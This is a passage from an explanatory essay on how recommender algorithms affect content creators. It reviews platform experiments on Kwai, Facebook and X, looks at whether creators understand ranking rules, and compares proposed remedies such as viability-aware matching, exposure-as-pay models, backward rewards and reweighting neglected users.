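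Experiments can also be too short to show how creators respond, since Hron and colleagues point out that creators often adapt only some time after a platform changes its algorithm. The test on Platform V lasted eight days, which is long enough to film an extra video but probably too short to build a new channel on a different subject. Kwai has found that the number of creators who upload each day rises too slowly to measure in a single experiment. Its engineers instead count how many new videos reach 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 exposures, and use a long-running combined experiment to see whether more creators become active. Relying on the exposure counts means assuming that creators who get more exposure will be more satisfied, which is part of what the experiment should test.

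The recommender may also react during a test. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a campaign changed at most one in 400 of the videos recommended to each treated user, yet total use of the platform rose by about 2% during the campaign week, and night-time use by nearly 15%. The paper attributes this to the algorithm adapting to the intervention, which extended the effect well beyond the videos the campaign had placed. Similarly, when a platform boosts a creator, the first extra viewers generate new data, and the algorithm may then send the creator more viewers or fewer. The 266% rise in exposure for small creators could therefore include the algorithm's reaction as well as the original boost.

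### Changes to the whole feed

When a platform changes the feed for everyone, it avoids a contaminated control group but has no control group for comparison, so any change in what creators make could have another cause.

The best-known example is Facebook's 2018 change to its main feed, which favoured posts that led people to interact with one another. Hron and colleagues write that Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, warned that the update was boosting junk and divisive content. They also write that the update increased negative political messaging in Poland.

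Peretti's complaint is mainly about which posts Facebook promoted. The Polish case is closer to a response by creators, since political parties decide what to post. A party could plausibly post more attacks if attacks drew more comments and the ranking rewarded comments. But Poland also held local elections in October 2018, and campaigns tend to become more negative as a vote approaches. Attributing the shift to Facebook with confidence would require knowing what the same parties did elsewhere, such as in leaflets or on television. The episode illustrates how creators might respond, but it doesn't show how large the response was.

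In a more recent case, X introduced a boost for mutual followers in July 2026. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced it as a "small tweak". In a statement that Hutchinson quotes, Bier said the algorithm had been missing data on mutual follows, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt "more like a battleground". He also expected the change to help groups form around shared interests.

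In X's testing, original posts reportedly rose by 1.8% and time spent on the platform fell by 0.13%. Bier's announcement doesn't include these figures, a sample size or a test period, so it is unclear whether the figures refer to this exact change. They deserve less weight than the experiments that researchers have written up in full.

If the figures are right, they match the pattern on Platform V, where people posted more and watched less when the feed contained fewer stars. Their interpretation depends on how X ran the test. If X randomly chose which users would see more of their friends, both groups' posts would reach about the same mix of treated and untreated friends, so the extra posts would come from what people saw. If X instead chose whose posts to boost, the extra posts could come from the additional replies those people received.

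Other accounts of the July change are anecdotal. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, Zvi (2026) found that posts from people he follows made up 37% of the first 300 in his feed, up from 27% in April. He also quotes users who were delighted to see their friends again, and a few who missed posts from strangers. One person's count can't separate the effect of the July change from that of other changes X made after April, and none of these reports measures how much people posted.

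Bier later wrote that X had given its reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). In the published code, the weight on a predicted reply rises only fourfold, from 5 to 20, so Bier may have meant that X added 15 to the weight. He didn't explain how X measured ragebait, and people seeing less of it wouldn't show that creators had stopped making it.

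### Do creators know how the ranking works?

Creators can react to their audience without understanding the algorithm. Models of whether creators leave assume only that a creator can see that a video got, say, 40 views and become discouraged. Models of how creators choose topics and quality assume that they can also work out which changes the ranking would reward. Hron and colleagues assume complete information, which they say may be reasonable where tools for profiling users are common.

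X is a good test of this because it has published more about its ranking than its competitors have. Some creators clearly pay attention. Four days after X released its weights in August, Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) pointed readers to a Business Insider report on how to work within the system.

But published code doesn't always lead to accurate beliefs. When X released its January code without the weights, some people used old ones. Zvi quotes two lists of posting advice from then and concludes that both seem to reflect only the old system. One recommends answering commenters because a reply that the author answers supposedly counts 75 times as much as a like. In the 2023 formula, it counted 75 times as much as a retweet, or 150 times as much as a like. The other list includes the claim that "Grok fully determines the algorithm", followed by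 a table of fixed weights that includes the 2023 penalty for reports.

Beliefs about links seem just as hard to change. Creators on X have long thought that the algorithm penalises posts with links to other sites. Bier said in 2026 that X had fixed this in 2025, and Zvi describes a small test by Philippe Lemoine that also suggests the penalty ended in spring or summer of that year. Yet in 2026 the statistician Nate Silver still left a link out of a post, saying it would kill engagement.

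Silver may have been right in practice even if the explicit penalty on links had gone. Zvi argues that the ranking still disadvantages links indirectly, because a person who leaves the site to read an article isn't liking or replying to the post. A creator who learns by trial and error that links do badly will make the same choice with or without an explicit penalty. This supports the argument that experience can partly replace knowledge of the formula, though experience helps only if the rules stay the same for long enough.

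Creators on X often don't have complete information about how its algorithm works. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from December 2026, Mick describes reading every release of the code with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Between August and December, he recorded five different values for the "not interested" penalty. He also found that X had reversed a rule within a week, so that its spam labels no longer apply to people for answering replies on their own posts. He still couldn't tell whether the rule against fishing for replies was in force. Most creators study the code less closely than he does, so their information must be far from complete.

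Creators who know what the ranking rewards may still not want to make it. Zvi says he has a few times found the "magic formula" for going viral on X, and that it always involves being at least slightly toxic and leaving room for disagreement. He adds that much good content, including his own blog posts, doesn't do this. Someone who publishes mainly for a blog's readers has less reason to adapt than someone who depends on X for an audience.

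A survey gives more systematic evidence that creators' beliefs about the algorithm don't always determine their behaviour. In *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, Shim and Jhaver (2026) asked 584 creators how they would handle a hateful comment. Each creator rated replying, deleting and ignoring for emotional safety, the impression it would make on the audience and its benefits with the recommendation algorithm, then said how likely they would be to do each.

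On average, the creators thought replying would help them most with the algorithm and deleting would help least. But these beliefs did not significantly predict what they said they would do. Their choices depended on what felt safe and how their response would look to their audience.

The survey measured intentions in an imagined situation, and a hateful comment is an unusual case because few people would answer abuse just to gain exposure. The ranking may affect creators more when they choose what to make and when to post it. Shim and Jhaver cite earlier research in which creators adjusted both to suit what they believed the algorithm favoured.

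## What can a platform change, and at what cost?

Creators notice how many viewers they get and how much they earn, even if they don't understand the ranking. A platform can change their audience through its recommendations and their earnings through its payments. Researchers have proposed ways to use both to stop creators from leaving or to get better content from them.

### Keeping creators when users always stay

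*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) models a platform whose creators leave if too few users see their work. Users in this model never leave, however poor their recommendations become.

In one of their examples, three creators sit on a line and each needs two users. A user's benefit falls with her distance from the creator she sees. Users 1 and 2 match creator 1 perfectly, user 4 matches creator 2, and user 6 matches creator 3, so each of these four users would get a benefit of 2 from her matching creator. User 3 would get 1.1 from creator 1 and 0.9 from creator 2. User 5 would get 1.1 from creator 2 and 0.9 from creator 3.

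| Recommendations | Total benefit in the first period | Total benefit in later periods |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees her best match | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| User 5 moves to creator 3, and user 3 to creator 2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Only user 3 moves, to creator 3 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

If the platform shows each user her best match, creator 3 has one viewer and leaves, and user 6 gets nothing from the creators who remain. Moving user 5 from creator 2 to creator 3 keeps creator 3 but leaves creator 2 one viewer short, so user 3 has to move from creator 1 to creator 2. These two users lose 0.2 each, and user 6 keeps her benefit of 2. Moving only user 3, to creator 3, would also keep all three creators, but she would get nothing from him.

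To find the best arrangement in general, let rᵢⱼ be user i's benefit from creator j, and let νⱼ be the number of users creator j needs. The platform sets xᵢⱼ = 1 if user i sees creator j, and yⱼ = 1 if it keeps creator j. It then maximises

Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1, xᵢⱼ ≤ yⱼ and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≥ νⱼyⱼ.

Under the last condition, the platform can use a creator only if it sends him enough users to keep him.

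This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. But Mladenov and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm always reaches at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best total. It adds creators one at a time, and it works because an extra creator helps users less when the platform already has many others.

For their simulations, Mladenov and colleagues used a quicker method that the proof doesn't cover. It lets yⱼ be a fraction, which makes the problem easy to solve, and then rounds the results. In preliminary tests it did about as well as adding creators one at a time and much better than user-centric ranking. When some topics were popular and others niche, an average of 42 creators survived, compared with 34 under user-centric ranking, and the average distance between users' interests and what they saw fell by 40%. In simulations based on MovieLens ratings and Twitter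 follower data, the method also kept more creators and gave users a higher average benefit. Some of the users whom user-centric ranking had served best were worse off.

The sacrifice is smaller if users care less about each further recommendation, because the platform can then put a subsidised post late in the session, where the user loses little and the creator still gets a view. X's cold-start slot, around position 15, is well placed for this if people scroll that far.

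### Why the problem is harder when users can leave

If users never leave, any user can count toward any creator's audience. Huttenlocher and colleagues point out that the platform can then keep a group of creators as long as the audiences they need add up to no more than the total number of recommendations. They also extend the 37% guarantee, with an arbitrarily small loss, to feeds that show each user several creators.

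Once users can leave too, a creator's audience has to come from people who find his work acceptable. Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that, in that case, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible engagement, not even 1%, unless P = NP. Their proof turns a well-known hard puzzle into a recommendation problem. The puzzle is to find, in a network of points joined by lines, the largest set of points with no line between any two of them.

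Suppose each point in a network is joined by lines to three others. Each point represents a creator who needs three viewers to stay, and each line represents a user who accepts only the two creators at its ends. A creator has only three possible viewers, so he stays only if the platform shows him to all of them. The platform shows each user one creator, so it can keep at most one of any two creators joined by a line. The groups of creators it can keep are therefore exactly the sets of unconnected points, and engagement is proportional to the size of the group. A fast method for finding good recommendations would also find large sets of unconnected points quickly, a problem known to be NP-hard even to approximate.

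A cube whose eight corners are creators and whose twelve edges are users shows how an early choice can go wrong. The best arrangement keeps all twelve users and four creators, no two of whom share an edge. If the platform first secures two creators at opposite corners, every other creator loses a viewer to one of them, and the platform ends up with two creators and six users.

A cube is easy to solve by hand, but large, irregular networks are difficult. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible platform, but a method could still do well on existing platforms.

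### Local Clustering and Creator Ranking

Huttenlocher and colleagues propose two faster methods. The first, Local Clustering, goes through the users one by one and checks a neighbourhood around each, small enough that everyone in it would accept every creator in it. If the neighbourhood contains at least K creators, and enough users without recommendations to satisfy a creator, the algorithm shows the same K creators to all of those users. Otherwise it moves on to the next user.

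Local Clustering guarantees a minimum share of the best engagement if every user belongs to a neighbourhood with enough users and creators to sustain itself. With three-dimensional vectors, the paper's main text gives this share as ē/27, where ē is the lowest match a user accepts, but the proof in the appendix gives ē/37, which is 1.4% when ē = 0.5. In one of the paper's examples that meets this condition, the algorithm reaches only about a fifth of the best engagement, because five outlying groups all depend on the same few users in the middle and Local Clustering gives those users to one group.

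The second method, Creator Ranking, starts with the creator who is hardest to satisfy, the one with the fewest users who would accept that creator and still have room in their feeds. It gives that creator as many of those users as it can, and drops the creator if there are still too few. It then recounts the available users and moves on to the next creator.

The methods give different results in the earlier example with Maya, who prefers sports but will barely accept travel. The travel creator has three possible viewers and needs all of them, while the sports creator has four and needs three. Creator Ranking assigns viewers to the travel creator first, including Maya, so everyone stays. Local Clustering finds only two users in the travel neighbourhood, too few to keep the creator, and puts Maya with the sports fans. The travel creator and his fans leave, just as they do under user-centric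 ranking.

In its simplest form, Creator Ranking can give the first creator too many viewers. Suppose two creators need four viewers each, and two viewers accept only the first creator, two accept only the second, and four accept either. The first creator gets six viewers and the second gets two. An improved version, CR2, later moves viewers away from creators who have more than they need.

CR2 is the algorithm that kept at least 80% of the best engagement in the simulations described earlier. But the simulated platforms had only a handful of creators, and nobody has proved a guarantee for CR2. Huttenlocher and colleagues did not simulate Local Clustering because their random platforms rarely had dense enough neighbourhoods.

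### Using exposure as pay

These methods treat a creator's audience as something he needs in order to stay, whereas Chen and colleagues treat it as a reward for effort. In their model, the platform earns money only from advertisements, and each unit of attention reduces a user's utility by the same amount, c, whether she gives it to a post or an advertisement. The better the posts, the more advertisements she will put up with before she leaves.

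A creator's quality is his ability θ multiplied by his effort. If the platform knows his ability, it can demand effort worth as much to him as his audience, so a creator with X viewers puts in effort u(X). Showing his work to one more user is worthwhile if

(her benefit from it) − c + θu′(X)V > 0,

where V is the total value that his interested viewers place on a unit of quality. The last term is the improvement that the extra viewer brings about for everyone else. It can justify showing the post to someone who gets nothing from it, which Chen and colleagues call an attention subsidy.

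Suppose a platform has 100 pottery fans and 300 users with other interests. A creator values an audience of X viewers at √X. Each fan's benefit equals the quality of the video, and every viewer loses 1 unit of benefit by watching.

| Potter's ability | Best audience | Quality | Users' net benefit | Net benefit if all the fans and nobody else watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Nobody | – | 0 | −10 |
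| 0.15 | 100 fans | 1.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.30 | 100 fans and 125 others | 4.5 | 225 | 200 |
| 0.50 | All 400 users | 10 | 600 | 400 |

In the third row, 125 people watch a pottery video they don't want and lose 1 each. The larger audience raises the video's quality from 3 to 4.5, so the 100 fans gain 1.5 each, and the total rises by 25. The platform has to show those 125 people fewer ads to make up for the unwanted video, but it can show the fans more ads.

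The potter's audience jumps from zero to 100 fans when his ability reaches 0.1. Chen and colleagues call this jump the attention cliff. With an ability of 0.15, he would make a video of quality 1.5 for all 100 fans, but for a single fan he would make one of quality 0.15, which isn't worth the fan's time. A small audience therefore leads to work that isn't worth even that audience's time. X and Instagram give new posts small trials mainly to find out which creators are good. The model leaves out this purpose, so the trials look wasteful in it.

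The cliff also hurts niche topics. If a topic has too few fans to make the effort worthwhile, even its most skilled creator gets no audience.

### How the ad-funded feed differs from the best one for users

If the platform knows everyone's ability and tastes, the feed that earns the most also benefits users the most, before counting advertisements. Advertisements cancel all of that benefit, so users would be better off with the same feed and no advertisements.

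In practice, creators know more about their own ability than the platform does, and users know more about how much they value quality. The platform can still make exposure depend on the quality of the finished work, which it can measure by showing a post to a few users first. Chen and colleagues cite Qian and Jain, who also study quality-dependent recommendations as a way to motivate effort that the platform can't observe.

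An able creator can match a weaker one's quality with less effort. If weak creators get an audience, able ones can work less and still be seen, so the platform excludes more weak creators. It also has to choose how much advertising to show without knowing how keen each fan is. If all fans get the same feed, the amount of advertising has to suit the least keen fan. The platform then acts as if everyone valued quality as little as that fan does, while a feed designed for users would use the average value they place on quality.

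The table below applies the paper's formulas to the pottery example, assuming abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and the value fans place on quality is spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.1.

| Ability a creator needs | Platform knows everything | Private information, best for users | Private information, ad-funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reach the fans | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.306 |
| To reach anyone else | 0.20 | 0.350 | 0.361 |
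| To reach everyone | 0.40 | 0.450 | 0.472 |

The feed that is best for users includes more creators than the ad-funded one and shows some of their work to more people who don't want it. In this model, a profit-seeking platform shows too few unwanted posts because it can't turn all of the resulting benefit into advertising revenue. The difference between the two feeds is small here because the fans are so alike. Hidden ability has a much larger effect, tripling the ability a creator needs to be seen at all.

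Rewarding creators with exposure also weakens their incentive to do better than necessary. In the ad-funded case, every potter with an ability between 0.306 and 0.361 makes videos of the same quality, and the more able among them work less.

### When cash replaces exposure

A platform can also pay creators directly instead of rewarding them with exposure. Giving creators exposure means forgoing revenue from ads that users could have watched instead. Exposure is cheaper than direct payment as long as an additional viewer is worth more to the creator than the platform would earn by showing that viewer an ad.

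Suppose one more viewer is worth 50/√X cents to a creator who already has X viewers, which is 5 cents at 100 viewers and 2.5 cents at 400. If an advertisement earns the platform 3 cents, the platform should expand his audience to about 280 and pay any further reward in cash. If an advertisement earns 4 cents, the platform should stop expanding his audience at about 160. Chen and colleagues show that when each extra viewer is worth less to a creator than the last, as here, only the most able creators get cash.

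Chen and colleagues' model predicts that platforms that earn more from advertising will show fewer unwanted posts, because they lose more revenue when they use users' attention to reward creators. Limits on targeted advertising could have the opposite effect by making each advertisement less profitable, so that platforms lose less revenue when they reward creators with exposure. No experiment has tested these predictions.

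They compare the result with TikTok's Creator Rewards and the YouTube Partner Program, which pay creators in addition to showing their work and often pay the leading creators large sums. The resemblance is weak evidence for the theory, since any scheme that paid a fixed amount per view would also give most of the money to the leading creators.

A payout rule can also conflict with what the ranking rewards. X no longer pays creators for replies, but its ranking favours posts that are likely to get replies, so a provocative post can still bring its author an audience.

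### Paying for what users would otherwise miss

A platform can also change payments by rewarding creators for serving people who have few alternatives. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao et al., 2023) explains why rewards that always rise with merit can lower user welfare. Such rewards give creators a reason to keep improving their match with a popular group, even when that group already has plenty to watch.

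The paper proposes "backward" rewards, which depend on how good the lower-ranked alternatives are. If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ are the creators' matches with one user, the creator ranked i-th receives

Σₖ₌ᵢⁿ ∫ fₖ(t) dt, with each integral running from σₖ₊₁ to σₖ,

where σₙ₊₁ = 0 and f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … ≥ fₙ ≥ 0. In a simple case, f₁ is 1 and the others are 0. The best match then earns σ₁ − σ₂, which is what the user would lose if he weren't there, and the other creators earn nothing from her.

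This changes the outcome of the first two-creator example, where both creators made videos for the 80 sports fans and neither served the 20 travel fans. Under the backward rule, two equally good sports creators earn nothing, because the fans would be served just as well if either one left. If one switches to travel, that creator earns 20 and the one who stays in sports earns 80. Neither then wants to change, and all 100 users have something to watch.

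However, sponsors pay for audiences whether or not users have alternatives. If sponsors pay s per viewer and the platform pays p per unit of backward reward, a creator who shares the sports audience earns 40s. Switching to travel content would earn him 20s + 20p, so he switches only if p is greater than s. According to EMARKETER's forecast, sponsors supply more than twice as much of creators' income as platforms do, so a new payout rule might not be enough.

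The rule could also drive away good creators who have close rivals. Two excellent sports creators who relied on platform payments would both earn nothing, and both might quit, even though fans need one of them.

### Giving more weight to neglected users

In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) model creators who try a small change in a random direction and keep it if it leaves them better off. This drops the assumption that creators can work out their best response.

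In one of their simulations, five creators serve one user in the centre and four around her. Users would do best with one creator each, and that arrangement is also an equilibrium. But two creators get stuck competing for the central user, and a third settles between two of the outer users without serving either well. When the platform halves the reward for serving the central user, the creators spread out and each user gets their own.

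The general method measures each group's satisfaction π and regularly updates its weight w by the rule

new w ∝ old w × exp(−απ),

where α sets the speed. With α = 0.5 and satisfaction levels of 0.8 and 0.2, the less satisfied group would count 4.5 times as much as the other after five updates if nothing else changed. The platform can use the weights to adjust creators' pay, to make the ranking more random for neglected users, or to consider more posts for them.

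Yao and colleagues compared the three options in simulations where all creators began by serving the largest group of users. Considering more posts worked best and helped every group. Changing creators' pay helped small groups but slightly hurt large ones. Making the ranking more random raised users' average benefit but made benefits more unequal.

They then tested the first option on Instagram Reels for three weeks. Each arm of the test had its own 3% of users and 3% of creators. Instagram normally considers only the most relevant 1% of new videos for each user. In the test, it considered the top 5% or more for groups with higher weights, and up to 90% for those with the highest.

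| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Likes per view | +1.13% |
| Topics watched per user | +0.71% |
| Views of videos less than two hours old | +3.7% |
| Active creators per day, over 1,000 followers | +0.17% |
| Active creators per day, other creators | +0.06% |

Yao and colleagues call the improvements for users statistically significant but don't say this about the figures for creators. Among the more popular creators, the number active each day was 0.2% lower in the first week and 0.48% higher in the third, so the effect may still have been growing.

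They take the results as a sign that many creators made content better suited to niche groups. A simpler explanation is that the usual 1% limit was too strict for some users, and a wider choice let the ranking find existing videos they liked. The test measured how many creators were active, not whether they changed topic. It also compared each group's like rate with that group's own rate over the previous two days, so a group that had always been poorly served would not have stood out.

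### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What the platform must know | What users give up | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching that keeps creators viable | Users' tastes and the audience each creator needs | Some see their second choice | At least 37% of the best total if users never leave |
| Creator Ranking | The same, plus the worst match each user accepts | Any acceptable creator may replace a favourite | At least 80% of the best engagement in one set of small simulations |
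| Exposure as pay | The quality of each post, and how abilities and tastes are distributed | Time spent on unwanted posts | Better work from able creators, but no audience for the weakest |
| Backward rewards | How good each user's alternatives are | Nothing directly | More varied topics, if the payments outweigh sponsorship |
| More weight for neglected users | How satisfied each group is | Possibly some less relevant new posts | 1.13% more likes per view on Instagram |

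Reweighting is the only one of these remedies tested on a real platform, and it needs the least information, because platforms already measure how often people like what they see. The audience a creator needs is much harder to measure, because the platform usually finds out only when the creator quits, and the creator may not come back.

### Who pays, and who chooses?

One objection to helping creators is that users see worse posts today, while the benefit may go to someone else. In another example from Mladenov and colleagues, one user's benefit drops from 1.4 to 0.6 so that nine others can each get 0.1 instead of nothing, which raises the total by only 0.1.

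They suggest that the platform subtract from the total a penalty equal to λ times the largest loss any single user suffers compared with her ideal feed. In this example, the platform would leave the user's feed unchanged if λ were above 1/7. A higher λ protects individuals better but saves fewer creators, and economics alone can't determine the right value. Spreading the loss across users would also help, since a user who sees one unwanted post a week hardly notices, while Maya never gets her favourite creator.

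Creators can also exploit a platform that tries to keep them. Suppose the sports creator in Maya's example claims to need four viewers when three would do. If the platform believes him, it can keep only one of the two creators. Keeping him is the better option, so it assigns Maya to him and lets the travel creator leave. His lie gains him one viewer and lowers total engagement from 5.5 to 3.87. Mladenov and colleagues leave such behaviour to future work. Chen and colleagues' design avoids the problem by rewarding measured quality instead of relying on what creators claim, but creators can distort that measure too if clickbait is measured as quality.

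Whether a subsidy keeps unpopular content on the platform depends on the method. The matching by Mladenov and colleagues keeps a creator only if doing so helps users overall, whereas Creator Ranking considers only whether a match is acceptable. Suppose three users match a popular creator perfectly, with a score of 1, and match an obscure one at 0.5, which they would just accept. Three others match the popular creator at 0.87 and would not accept the obscure one. Each creator needs three viewers. Creator Ranking serves the obscure creator first and assigns him the three users who would accept him, although they all prefer the popular one. Total engagement is 4.1, compared with 5.6 if the popular creator had everyone. A platform could guard against this by calculating the long-run result of both rankings and using the better one.

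Somebody also has to decide whose benefit counts. Mladenov and colleagues add up the benefits of all users and call the result fair in a utilitarian sense, but accept that other principles may sometimes be more appropriate. An ad-funded platform counts a benefit only as far as it can earn advertising revenue from it. With news and politics, the choice of which creators to keep could affect public debate, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the platform subsidised creators because it predicted they would otherwise leave or because it favoured them.

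User-centric ranking also determines which creators survive, although nobody has to justify the result. A fixed rule, such as a guaranteed trial for accounts below a certain size, is easier for outsiders to check than a prediction about who will quit. But some of its help goes to creators who would have stayed anyway.
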